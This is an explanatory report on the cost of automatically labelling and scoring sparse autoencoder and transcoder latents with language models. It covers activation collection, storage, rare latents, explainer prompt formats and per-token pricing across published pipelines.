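# The cost of automatically labelling and scoring millions of sparse autoencoder latents

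## What is labelled, and what makes up the cost

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in plain words, what the internal parts of another respond to. In much of this work, the parts are the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that splits the model's internal activity into thousands or millions of signals. A person spending five minutes on each latent would need more than 600 working years to label 16 million of them. Using a language model instead costs money for every label, because companies charge by the token.

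### Latents and dictionaries

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Google DeepMind (2024) describes activations as a map of the relationships between the words a user has entered. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, and each list holds 5,376 numbers (architecture printout in Ji, *Gemma explained*, 2025).

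Studying a model's neurons, its individual units, one at a time reveals little because most of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers use sparse autoencoders in the hope that the model's concepts lie along directions, which are particular combinations of many numbers, and that training can find them.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large public set of dictionaries, write the network in two lines:

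```
f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)
x̂    = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec
```

Here x is the list of activations for one token. The first line, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a function σ that sets all but a few values to zero. The result, f(x), is a much longer list than x, and each position in it is one latent. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds x from the few latents that are not zero. Each latent has one column of W_dec, which is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds that direction scaled by the latent's value. The full set of latents for one place in the model is the dictionary. A common width in Gemma Scope 2 is 262,144 latents, which is about 49 for every number in x for Gemma 3 27B.

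Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the number of active latents. (The average number active on one token is called the L0, and the target in Gemma Scope 2 is between 10 and 150.) This objective involves no words or concepts, so training gives each latent an encoder row, a decoder column and an index number, but no description. Someone has to find out afterwards what the latent responds to. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, has a page for latent 27122 at layer 10 of Gemma 3 27B, but the page has no explanation. For latent 149340 at layer 59, it shows the label "technical multilingual texts", written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but no score for how good the label is.

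Both of those latents belong to transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP, the block in each layer that processes every token separately, and learns to predict the MLP's output. Labelling works the same way for both. Many papers call latents "features", but McDougall and colleagues use that word only for the concepts that the subject model is supposed to contain, because a trained latent may not match one.

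### One latent, three steps

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) follows a single latent through the process to show which steps take the most work.

The first step is to collect text on which the latent fires. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the subject model and its autoencoder and recorded where each latent was active. This latent fired on fragments such as "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and stayed at zero on a great many other passages.

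Next, an explainer model writes a short description of the pattern. This pipeline uses Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which receives 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked. For this latent, it described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".

That explanation sounds plausible, but so do many wrong ones, so the last step tests it. A scorer receives the explanation and some passages that the explainer has not used, only some of which activate the latent. In the example there are five: one about needing to go back, one about the term "regression", one about game species that "were driven" somewhere, one that names a baritone and one about students entering. The scorer marks each passage 1 if it predicts that the latent fires there and 0 if not, here 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and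 a program checks these answers against the recorded activations.

Passages where a latent doesn't fire matter as much as passages where it does. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" would match every passage where the unit fires but be wrong about most of the places where the word occurs.

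### From neurons to latents

The three steps predate the large dictionaries. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, May 2023) introduced them and applied them to neurons. GPT-4 wrote each explanation and then scored it by simulation, predicting the neuron's activation on every token from the explanation alone. The team did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model.

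OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more on its own measure, and conceded that the vast majority scored badly. It also listed as a limitation that the procedure was "quite compute intensive". In an outside test, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident.

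Part of the trouble was that a neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which no short phrase describes. Latents seemed likely to be easier to describe, and within months *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied OpenAI's protocol to them. The researchers took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, kept the 20 fragments with the highest activation for each latent and gave five of those to GPT-4 to explain. They scored the explanation on just 640 tokens per latent. A random sample of that size would contain no strong activation for any but the most common latents, so they mixed random fragments with ones they had picked for high activation. That choice biases the score, and Paulo and colleagues attribute it to the cost of simulation, which would have been too high over hundreds of examples per latent.

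Dictionaries then grew too large for the method. Gao and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2023 explanations, trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They judged it "extremely expensive" to use GPT-4 simulation to test whether a label was too broad, so they used a much cruder technique that describes a latent by short token patterns with wildcards. They reported its results for GPT-2 Small.

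### How many there are

The table gives the number of units in some models and published dictionaries, with neuron counts included for comparison. Where a dictionary exists for every layer, the total is the dictionary's width times the number of layers.

| Subject model | What there is to label | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 SAEs of about 25,000 latents | about 300,000 |
| GPT-2 XL | MLP neurons | 307,200 |
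| Llama-3.1-8B | MLP neurons, 32 layers of 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 SAEs of 131,072 latents | 5.5 million |
| GPT-4 | one SAE | 16 million |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 transcoders of 262,144 latents | 16.25 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | one SAE | 34 million |

The GPT-2 Small set comes from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, and its dozen dictionaries together hold about as many latents as GPT-2 XL has neurons. The jump in the table comes more from the dictionaries than from the six years of model growth between GPT-2 and Gemma 3. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.5 times as many neurons as OpenAI labelled in 2023, whereas the Gemma 3 27B transcoders have 53 times as many latents.

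Some of these totals overstate the work because they include dead latents, which stopped firing during training and so have no activating text to describe. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens, and by that test 7 percent of their 16 million latents were dead. Of Anthropic's 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, only 12 million were alive.

Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025), released that December, contains several versions of the set of 16.25 million transcoder latents. The versions differ in sparsity (two levels), in whether they have an extra linear connection, and in whether they are for the base model or the version tuned for chat. If every combination is present, the release has eight sets and 130 million latents. Labels do not carry over automatically from one set to another, because each training run produces its own latents. A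 project would normally pick one set, so a complete labelling would cover 16.25 million latents.

### The cost equation

Four quantities make up the bill:

```
total = activation collection
      + N × ( explanation tokens × price
            + scored examples × tokens per example × price )
      + storage and serving
```

N is the number of latents that somebody decides to label, which may be far smaller than the dictionary.

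The compute needed to collect activations does not grow with N, because one pass of text through the subject model records the activations of every latent in the dictionary, whether the project goes on to label ten of them or all of them. This compute does depend on the size of the dictionary. Running all 62 encoders for Gemma 3 27B takes about 87 billion multiplications per token (62 × 262,144 × 5,376), roughly three times what the model itself needs. Wide dictionaries also contain more latents that rarely fire, and collecting enough examples of those takes more text.

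The bracketed term grows in direct proportion to N because each latent needs its own explainer call and scorer calls, and labelling one latent doesn't reduce the work for the next. Doubling the number of latents therefore doubles this cost, unless a provider offers a volume discount.

Storage also grows with N, since each latent adds a label, some scores and usually a set of activating examples. The cost of serving labels to the people and programs that look them up depends more on traffic than on N.

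**Tokens and prices.** Providers quote separate prices per million input tokens and per million output tokens. Input tokens make up the prompt, which contains the instructions, the worked examples and the passages. Output tokens are what the model writes in reply. Output usually costs several times more, because a model produces its reply one token at a time but can process a whole prompt in parallel. Each "tokens × price" in the equation is therefore a sum of two products, one for input and one for output.

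Nearly all the tokens used in labelling are input. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, measured 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens for one explanation in July 2024. Scoring uses more tokens. Paulo and colleagues count 17,000 input tokens and 240 output tokens to test one explanation on 100 passages by detection, where the scorer judges whole passages. At one dollar per million input tokens, the input costs 1.7 cents per latent, or $17,000 per million latents. Output at five times that price would add about 7 percent.

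The scorer handles five passages per call, so 100 passages take twenty calls, each beginning with the same instructions and worked examples. This repeated text makes up 11,900 of the 17,000 input tokens. Prompt caching lets the provider store the computation for an identical opening and reuse it in later calls at a lower price. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate, caching cuts the input bill for detection by 63 percent. The repeated text must come first in the prompt, because a change near the beginning alters the computation for everything after it.

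A group that runs an open model on its own hardware pays for machine time, so its price per token depends on how fast the model runs. EleutherAI ran a compressed version of Llama 3 70B on a single graphics card, with caching switched on, and measured 3.1 seconds per explanation. Generating a million explanations one after another would occupy that card for 36 days, before any scoring. Serving software can shorten this considerably by processing many calls at once.

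Prices go out of date within months, but the token counts from an old experiment can still be multiplied by current prices to estimate the cost today, as long as the prompts stay the same.

Published costs for actual labelling runs are rare, but *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labelling and scoring 540 latents of Llama 3.2 1B for approximately $50, using the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. Explanations cost $5 and scoring cost $45. Scoring used 100 passages for detection and another 100 for fuzzing, a variant in which the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. At the same rate of a little over nine cents per latent, the 16.25 million transcoder latents of Gemma 3 27B would cost about $1.5 million, including some $1.35 million for scoring.

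## Collecting the text on which each latent fires

The $1.5 million estimate for Gemma 3 27B covers only explanations and scores. A project first has to run text through the subject model and record where each latent fires. For ten million tokens, this costs less than ten dollars of machine time, even with 5.5 million latents. But the rarest latents fire only a few times in ten million tokens, and some don't fire at all.

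### From text to a record of firings

A program cuts the corpus into contexts of equal length (256 tokens in Paulo and colleagues' work) and runs the subject model on them in batches. At each layer that has a dictionary, it runs the encoder on every token's activations, x. For each nonzero value in the result, f(x), it saves the value, the latent's number and the token's position in the corpus. To find a latent's activating examples later, it looks up the saved positions and copies the surrounding text.

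EleutherAI's delphi library works this way, and its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, recommends collecting at least 10 million tokens. The library splits the saved files by latent number, so a job that labels one range of latents loads only the files for that range. Passages with no saved activations for a latent can serve as its non-activating examples, so scoring doesn't need a second pass over the text.

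Collection is fast because the subject model only has to read text, not generate it. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a run on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines could process 3 billion tokens in six hours. Goodfire was collecting data to train a dictionary, but labelling needs the same pass through the model.

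### Why one pass serves every latent

A forward pass, in which the model reads text and computes its activations, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. *PULSE* (2026), which uses latents to choose worked examples for prompts, applies this rule to Llama 3.1 8B and gets 16 billion operations per token, excluding the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's encoder has one weight for each pair of a latent and a number in x, and each weight also takes two operations per token.

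Gemma 2 9B makes a convenient example because Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released dictionaries for all of its layers. Its technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives 42 layers, 9.24 billion parameters and 3,584 numbers in x. With 131,072 latents per layer, the operations for one token are:

```
subject model    2 × 9.24 billion        = 18.5 billion
one encoder      2 × 3,584 × 131,072     =  0.94 billion
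42 encoders      42 × 0.94 billion       = 39.5 billion
```

Encoding all 42 layers therefore takes about twice as much compute as running the model. The ratio rises to 2.4 if the program skips the model's last step, predicting the next token, which uses 0.92 billion of the parameters and is not needed to collect the text.

Recording a single latent would take the 18.5 billion operations for the model plus 7,168 for that latent's row of the encoder. Recording all 131,072 latents in the layer takes 19.4 billion operations, only 5 percent more. Recording 42 layers instead of one triples the number of operations but yields 42 times as many latents. *From Input to Output* (2026), which compares ways of gathering evidence about latents, likewise counts a pass over a corpus once, however many layers and latents it serves.

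At two bytes per weight, the 42 encoders take up 39.5 GB and the model another 18.5 GB, so they don't fit together on a graphics card with 40 GB. The program can handle the layers in groups instead, but then it has to run the model over the corpus once for each group.

At 100 trillion operations per second, about a third of an Nvidia A100's rated maximum, a card would take 1.6 hours to run ten million tokens through Gemma 2 9B and all 42 encoders. Real runs are slower because they also move and save data. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports about 5 hours on one A100 for 24 million tokens, with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. The calculation above gives just over an hour and a half for that many tokens, even with Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries of that width, so it is safer to triple the estimate.

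Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, report GPU costs equivalent to $1.79 per A100-hour. At that rate, processing the ten million tokens would cost $3 to $9. Labelling the same 5.5 million latents at nine cents each would cost about half a million dollars.

### Storage

The size of the record follows from how many latents are active on each token:

```
storage = tokens × L0 × bytes per entry
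```

An entry needs about 10 bytes: two for the value, four for the latent's number and four for the token's position. Paulo and colleagues list an L0 of between 30 and 66 for each of the 42 dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 latents, and these add up to 1,822. So each token produces 1,822 of a possible 5.5 million entries, which take up 18 KB. Ten million tokens produce 182 GB, a little over 4 GB per layer. The formula can be checked against *Circuit Insights*, which stored about 12 GB per layer for 24 million tokens. That is 500 bytes per token, or 50 entries of 10 bytes.

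Dropping the zeros makes this manageable. At two bytes per value, a record with the zeros left in would take 110 TB.

A project might also save the model's activations so that it can encode them with another dictionary later. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) points out that this lets dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities share one set of forward passes. But activations take up much more space than latents, because few of their values are zeros that can be left out. For Gemma 2 9B they would take 3 TB per ten million tokens, about 17 times as much as the latents. Goodfire's activations for 3 billion tokens took about 33 TB for a single layer, even after compression. If the project already has all the dictionaries it wants to label, it can run their encoders during the same pass and avoid storing the activations.

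**Keeping only some examples.** The other way to save space is to keep a fixed number of passages per latent. The program holds a short ranked list for each latent and replaces the weakest passage whenever it finds a stronger one. It can maintain a random sample in a similar way. Storage then depends on the number of latents, not the length of the corpus. With 140 passages of 32 tokens per latent, and six bytes for each token's ID and activation, the 5.5 million latents of Gemma 2 9B need 148 GB. The full record is larger than this for any corpus longer than about 8 million tokens.

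The saving is much larger on a long corpus. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1.5 billion tokens to study Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, with a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents at each of three layers. With 100 latents active on each token, a full record would take 1.5 TB per layer. But the explainer received only ten 64-token contexts per latent: the five with the strongest activation and five drawn at random from the rest. These would fit in 4 GB.

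The disadvantage is that the program discards the other firings, so if the project later wants weaker examples in its prompts, it has to run the corpus again unless it also kept a random sample. Choi and colleagues kept only the strongest examples for each neuron and found that the behaviour they wanted to explain sometimes depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover.

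### Rare latents

The number of examples a project can expect for a latent is:

```
expected examples = firing frequency × tokens
```

Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 40 activating examples and, in their experiments on prompt design, score each explanation on another 100. For a latent that fires once per million tokens, collecting all 140 examples takes 140 million tokens, 14 times the corpus they used. It may take even more, because a latent can fire on several neighbouring tokens, which together provide only one example.

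Wide dictionaries make the shortage worse. The average firing frequency is L0 divided by the number of latents, and L0 hardly changes as dictionaries grow. The 16,384-latent dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B have an L0 of around 40, so the average latent fires about 24,000 times in ten million tokens. At 131,072 latents, the average is about 3,300. The shortage arises because latents fire at unequal rates, since 3,300 firings for each latent would still be plenty.

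Paulo and colleagues counted the latents that had too little text. The percentages are averages per layer for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens, and the group below 200 includes the latents that never fired.

| Latents per layer | Corpus | Context length | Fired fewer than 200 times | Never fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| 131,072 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | not given | 5% |
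| 131,072 | the Pile | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16,384 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | about 10% | not given |

Over 42 layers, 15 percent is about 826,000 latents with no text to show an explainer. Both changes to the text reduced that number without adding tokens. Longer contexts cut it to about 275,000. The dictionaries were trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens, and some latents probably respond only after more text than a 256-token context can hold. Switching from RedPajama-v2, which is web text, to the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the dictionaries' training data, cut it to about 55,000.

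The choice of corpus made little difference to label quality. The median detection score was 0.76 with the Pile and 0.74 with RedPajama-v2, against 0.51 for random explanations. So the corpus mainly determines which latents can get a label. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionary has learned more latents specific to its training data, which would explain why so many of its latents stop firing when the corpus changes. A latent that fires only on text like that training data may matter little to someone who uses the model on other kinds of text.

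These results also cast doubt on calling a latent dead because it didn't fire in 10 million tokens, since most of the latents that didn't fire on RedPajama-v2 must have fired on the Pile. If firings were independent, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−n), where n is the expected number of firings. A latent that fires an average of three times per 10 million tokens would then not fire at all in 5 percent of samples that size. But in practice firings cluster. A latent for a narrow subject may fire dozens of times in one document and never in the next thousand, so the number of different documents matters as well as the number of tokens.

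A project can also construct text instead of searching a corpus for it. *From Input to Output* describes putting candidate tokens from the model's vocabulary, nearly 256,000 of them for Gemma 2 2B, into short contexts and checking which ones activate the latent. In its comparison across five layers, this method processed 86 percent more tokens than one pass over the corpus used for Neuronpedia's pages on the same model. That count excludes calls to the language model that directs the search. Short contexts are also unlikely to activate a latent that responds to something built up over several paragraphs.

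### How much text projects use

Neuronpedia uses the smallest corpora. For a set of Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries, it uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or 3.1 million tokens, and for Gemma 2 2B it uses 36,864 prompts, or 4.7 million tokens. A corpus of this size is quick to run and contains plenty of examples of common latents firing, but few of rare ones. One of the Llama latents, labelled "phrases related to pricing, particularly costs per unit", has a firing frequency of 0.001 percent. It should fire about 31 times in the corpus, which is fewer than the 40 examples that Paulo and colleagues put in a single prompt.

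Counting firings takes far less space than saving them, since it requires only one running total per latent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a study of latents that fire unusually often, measured firing frequencies over 100 million tokens for the dictionaries trained for the study. On that much text, a latent that fires once per million tokens should fire about 100 times.

In the 1.5 billion tokens that Zhuo and colleagues used, each of the 1,048,576 latents in each dictionary fired at least once, and the average latent would have fired about 143,000 times. This complete coverage was probably due to both the amount of text and its source, which was the same mixture as the training data. The results from the Pile show how much a matching source helps. However, a latent that fires only once yields one context, and the explainer's prompt has room for ten.

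Transluce, the research group of Choi and colleagues, drew on the largest pool of text, which combined a 10-billion-token subset of the web collection FineWeb with the million conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M. It may have processed much less. Each web sequence contains only 65 tokens of text, after a 30-token opening in the chat format, and the group says its samples contain equal numbers of web and chat sequences. If that means one web sequence per conversation, the run covered about 2 million sequences, or at most 190 million tokens.

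The group was describing neurons, which are rarely at exactly zero, so it had plenty of activations. More text gave it stronger examples and let it divide the data into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing between them and one for testing. The conversations added the kind of text that a chat model processes in use.

The next table applies these corpus sizes to the 42 dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B. The hours are based on an assumed speed of 100 trillion operations per second, so a real run could take three times as long.

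| Tokens | Expected firings of a once-per-million latent | A100-hours | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million | 3 | 0.5 | 57 GB |
| 10 million | 10 | 1.6 | 182 GB |
| 140 million | 140 | 23 | 2.6 TB |
| 1.5 billion | 1,500 | 240 | 27 TB |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 1,600 | 182 TB |

Even if the hours for 1.5 billion tokens tripled, they would cost about $1,300 at the 2024 rate, far less than the half a million dollars for labels. Storing the full record is harder, but keeping only a fixed number of passages per latent makes that unnecessary.

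A long run doesn't have to keep encoding every latent either. After 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, 70 percent of the latents already have at least 200 firings. The dictionaries of Lieberum and colleagues compare each latent with its own threshold, so the program can remove the rows for these latents from the encoder and continue with the other 30 percent. This cuts the total from 58 billion operations per token to about 30 billion. It wouldn't work for the dictionaries of Zhuo and colleagues, which keep the 100 highest values on each token, because the program has to compute every latent to find those values.

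## Writing the explanations with a language model

Once a project has collected activating examples, an explainer can label each latent in a single call. The cost depends mainly on the length of the prompt. Researchers have cut the prompt to less than half its original length without making the labels worse. Several additions they tried barely improved the scores.

### What one call contains

The prompt opens with instructions. In theirs, Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer that it will see fragments of text with the important words between double angle brackets, and ask for a short description of the pattern. They forbid lists of alternatives and any mention of the brackets. The last line of the reply must follow a fixed format so that a program can extract the label.

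Worked examples come next. One has three fragments with "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" in brackets, followed by a sample answer about common idioms with a positive sentiment. The latent's own examples come last.

EleutherAI measured the length of each part in July 2024:

| Part of the call | Tokens | Same for every latent? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and worked examples | 397 | yes |
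| The latent's activating examples | 566 | no |
| Answer | 30 | no |

Caching the 397 tokens that never change, at a tenth of the normal rate, cuts the input bill by 37 percent.

### Token lists and marked text

OpenAI's 2023 prompt showed the explainer a list with one token per line, followed by a tab and the neuron's activation. EleutherAI's pipeline keeps the text whole and marks the active tokens. The fragment about being over the moon looks like this in the two formats:

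```
list of pairs        marked text

and     0            and he was <<over the moon>> to find
he      0
was     0            Activations: ("over", 5), ("the", 6), ("moon", 9)
over    5
the     6
moon    9
to      0
find    0
```

The list of tokens and activations needs about four times as many tokens as the text itself, because each token is followed by a tab, a number (usually zero) and a line break. For each neuron, OpenAI used five excerpts of 64 tokens, so 320 tokens of text became about 1,280 tokens of prompt.

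In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) tested four shorter prompt formats on GPT-2 XL neurons. Each format kept OpenAI's instructions and worked examples but presented the text differently. The researchers scored the explanations by simulation. The scores below are for neurons drawn at random from every layer.

| Format | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 as explainer | Score, GPT-4 as explainer |
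|---|---|---|---|
| List of token and activation pairs | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Plain text, then a list of the most active tokens | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Text with the active tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Brackets and a list | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Brackets and a list with activation values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 |

With GPT-3.5, every new format outperformed the original by a statistically significant margin, but with GPT-4 the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Five of the researchers also rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. Plain text with a list raised the average rating from 3.49 to 4.31 for GPT-3.5, but only from 4.37 to 4.40 for GPT-4.

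So the weaker model had trouble with the format, and a better format brought it close to GPT-4. Running all five prompts cost $2.50 per thousand neurons with GPT-3.5 and $200 with GPT-4. If cost is proportional to prompt length, switching from GPT-4 with the original list to GPT-3.5 with plain text made each explanation nearly 200 times cheaper, with about the same score and rating.

### What a million explanations cost

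EleutherAI priced its measured call on 30 July 2024 at $160 per million latents with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the 16.25 million transcoder latents of Gemma 3 27B, that would have been $2,600 or about $55,000. Both models are now old, but the token counts give a formula for any other:

```
cost per million latents = 963 × input price + 30 × output price
```

A model that charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens would cost $1,113 per million latents without caching.

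Paulo and colleagues later put the cost of their own setup at $200 per million latents, which is too low for the prompt they used. The prompt contains 40 examples of 32 tokens each, or 1,280 tokens per latent, so a million latents require 1.28 billion tokens. Their table of scoring costs implies a price of about $0.34 per million tokens for Llama 70B. At that price, the example text alone would cost about $435.

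If the instructions and worked examples still take 397 tokens and the answer 30, they bring the total to about $580. The prompt also includes example numbers, brackets around the active tokens and a list of their activation values. If these add another 20 tokens per example, each call uses about 2,500 tokens, and explaining a million latents costs about $850.

The $200 figure may come from the shorter 2024 call, whose 566 tokens of examples and 30 tokens of output would cost $203 per million latents at the Llama price if the repeated part of the prompt were free. A project that copies the 40-example prompt should budget about four times the published figure.

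Scoring costs much more than writing the explanations, even at $850. Detection with the same model costs $5,880 per million latents by Paulo and colleagues' figures, about seven times as much.

The choice of model can affect the cost more than any of this. The project that labelled 540 latents of Llama 3.2 1B paid $5 for its explanations, or about $9,300 per million latents. With a prompt of 2,500 tokens, that is $3.70 per million tokens, roughly the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in EleutherAI's estimate and eleven times the Llama price.

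### Which extra spending improved the scores

Paulo and colleagues changed one part of the process at a time and scored the explanations of more than 500 latents. Most of the tests used Gemma 2 9B's wide dictionaries, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. The table gives median accuracy on detection and on fuzzing, which checks whether the right tokens are marked. Random explanations score 0.51 on both.

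| Change | Effect on cost | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples to 40 | 960 more tokens of text | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| 40 examples to 60 | 640 more tokens of text | 0.76 to 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.73 |
| Strongest examples to an even spread | none | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Add activation values | a few tokens per active token | 0.75 to 0.76 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Add chain of thought | longer answers | 0.76 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.73 |
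| Llama 8B to Llama 70B as explainer | higher price per token | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Llama 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | about nine times the price | 0.76 to 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.75 |

These effects are all small compared with the differences between latents. With the standard prompt, the middle half of the latents scored between 0.67 and 0.86 on fuzzing. A project short of money could use ten examples instead of forty, which would lower the score by 0.03.

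**Choice of examples.** Drawing examples from the whole range of activations costs nothing extra and helped about as much as using four times as many. An explainer given only the strongest examples tends to write a label that is too narrow. For one latent, the narrow label described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range showed that the latent also fires on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the broader label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

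Using examples from the whole activation range can also lower a label's score. Another latent's strongest examples were clearly about food and leftovers, and the label based on them scored 0.89. When given examples from the whole range, the explainer wrote a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely better than chance. A mixed prompt is a compromise. Zhuo and colleagues chose one because the strongest contexts were often nearly identical, and the explainer tended to follow their literal wording.

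The test favours an even spread of examples because it takes ten activating examples from each tenth of the activation range. Someone interested only in strong activations would have less reason to include weak ones. With embedding scoring, which compares the label with each passage by vector similarity, the strongest examples did best, at 0.70 against 0.68.

With chain-of-thought prompting, the explainer lists the active tokens, looks for patterns around them and states a hypothesis before giving a label. This reasoning takes about 150 tokens in the worked example. If it is as long in real answers, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, it makes the measured call of 963 input tokens two thirds more expensive. EleutherAI found in 2024 that the extra reasoning made the explainer focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. That result comes from a compressed Llama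 3 70B, so it may not hold for newer models trained to reason.

**Information about the output.** A latent's decoder direction also affects which token the model predicts next. Multiplying that direction by the model's output matrix gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The latent most strongly promotes the tokens with the highest logits. EleutherAI added these tokens to the prompt and found no significant improvement for latents of GPT-2 or Llama 3 8B.

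For some latents, detection scores are unlikely to show the benefit of giving the explainer a list of the tokens the latent promotes. In Pythia, a small model, EleutherAI examined a latent that fires on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. It promotes "her", "she", "herself" and their variants. With that list, the explainer could connect the latent to female pronouns. Detection would still score this label poorly, because it tests whether a label predicts where the latent fires, and this label describes the latent's effect on the model's output.

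The list of tokens that a latent promotes and suppresses is short, so leaving it out saves little. Zhuo and colleagues include the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens, and have the explainer write labels such as "Say however" for latents that mainly affect the output. Their instructions are several hundred words long, but they are the same in every call, so a provider can cache them. Their explainer can also answer "Uninterpretable" instead of making up a label, which doesn't change the cost of the call.

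Bills and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanation scores rose with the explainer's capabilities, but that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Paulo and colleagues found that scores also rose from Llama 8B to Llama 70B, but hardly rose from Llama 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tuned their prompt for Llama, so Claude might have done better with a prompt tuned for it.

A person's labels for 100 latents scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, no better than the models' labels. On simulation, the human labels scored 0.36, higher than Claude's 0.30 and Llama 70B's 0.29. Detection and fuzzing may therefore be too easy to show the benefit of a better explainer. On these results, a mid-sized open model was the sensible choice for a million labels in 2024, and paying for the largest explainer made sense only for latents that somebody planned to study closely.

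### Neuronpedia's prompt

Neuronpedia offers several ways to generate a label. One method, *oai_token-act-pair*, uses OpenAI's list of tokens and activations, which Johnny Lin modified to work with newer models and longer contexts. The site's own prompts produce much shorter labels. For one latent at layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, using one of the site's prompts, wrote "-router", while o4-mini, using OpenAI's format, wrote a full sentence about routing libraries and route components. Both the explainer and the prompt differ between these labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

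A newer Neuronpedia prompt, `np_max-act-logits`, gives the explainer the activating passages, the most active token in each, the token after it and the tokens that the latent promotes. The explainer then tries four methods in order and stops at the first that succeeds. Method 1 uses only the most active tokens. If they are all the same, or share something specific, the explainer uses that as the label. Methods 2 and 3 are for latents that mainly affect the output. Method 4 uses the passages as a whole.

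This order suits latents that respond to a particular word. It fails when the most active token is always the same but the meaning depends on the surrounding words, because the explainer finds an answer before it reaches method 4. It is also expensive, since the explainer receives every kind of evidence for every latent and reasons about which to use before answering.

### Choosing the evidence with an embedder

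*Not all features are created equal*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes AIR (Auto-Interpretability Router), a cheaper protocol for making that choice. AIR uses a sentence embedder, a small model that turns each text into a vector so that similar texts have similar vectors.

AIR starts with a latent's ten strongest examples, without duplicates, and considers eight kinds of evidence:

- the most active token, the token before it or the token after it
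- a short, medium or long stretch of text around the most active token
- the tokens that the latent promotes or the tokens that it suppresses

For each kind, the embedder converts the snippets into vectors, and a program uses these to calculate a score. The score is higher when the latent's snippets are similar to each other, and lower when they are similar to the average snippet from all the latents, because such snippets are generic. For example, if a latent always fires on a comma, its most active tokens match perfectly but give the explainer very little information.

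The explainer's prompt includes only the kind of evidence with the highest score. A short fixed instruction is then enough, without worked examples or reasoning. The answers averaged fewer than five tokens.

The test used 500 latents drawn at random from the Gemma 3 27B transcoders, the same set of 16.25 million used as an example above. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote all the explanations and scored them by fuzzing, with ten activating and ten non-activating passages per latent. AIR used one-ninth as many tokens as Neuronpedia's prompt and one-sixtieth as many as OpenAI's. It also scored slightly higher than Neuronpedia's prompt, which scored higher than OpenAI's.

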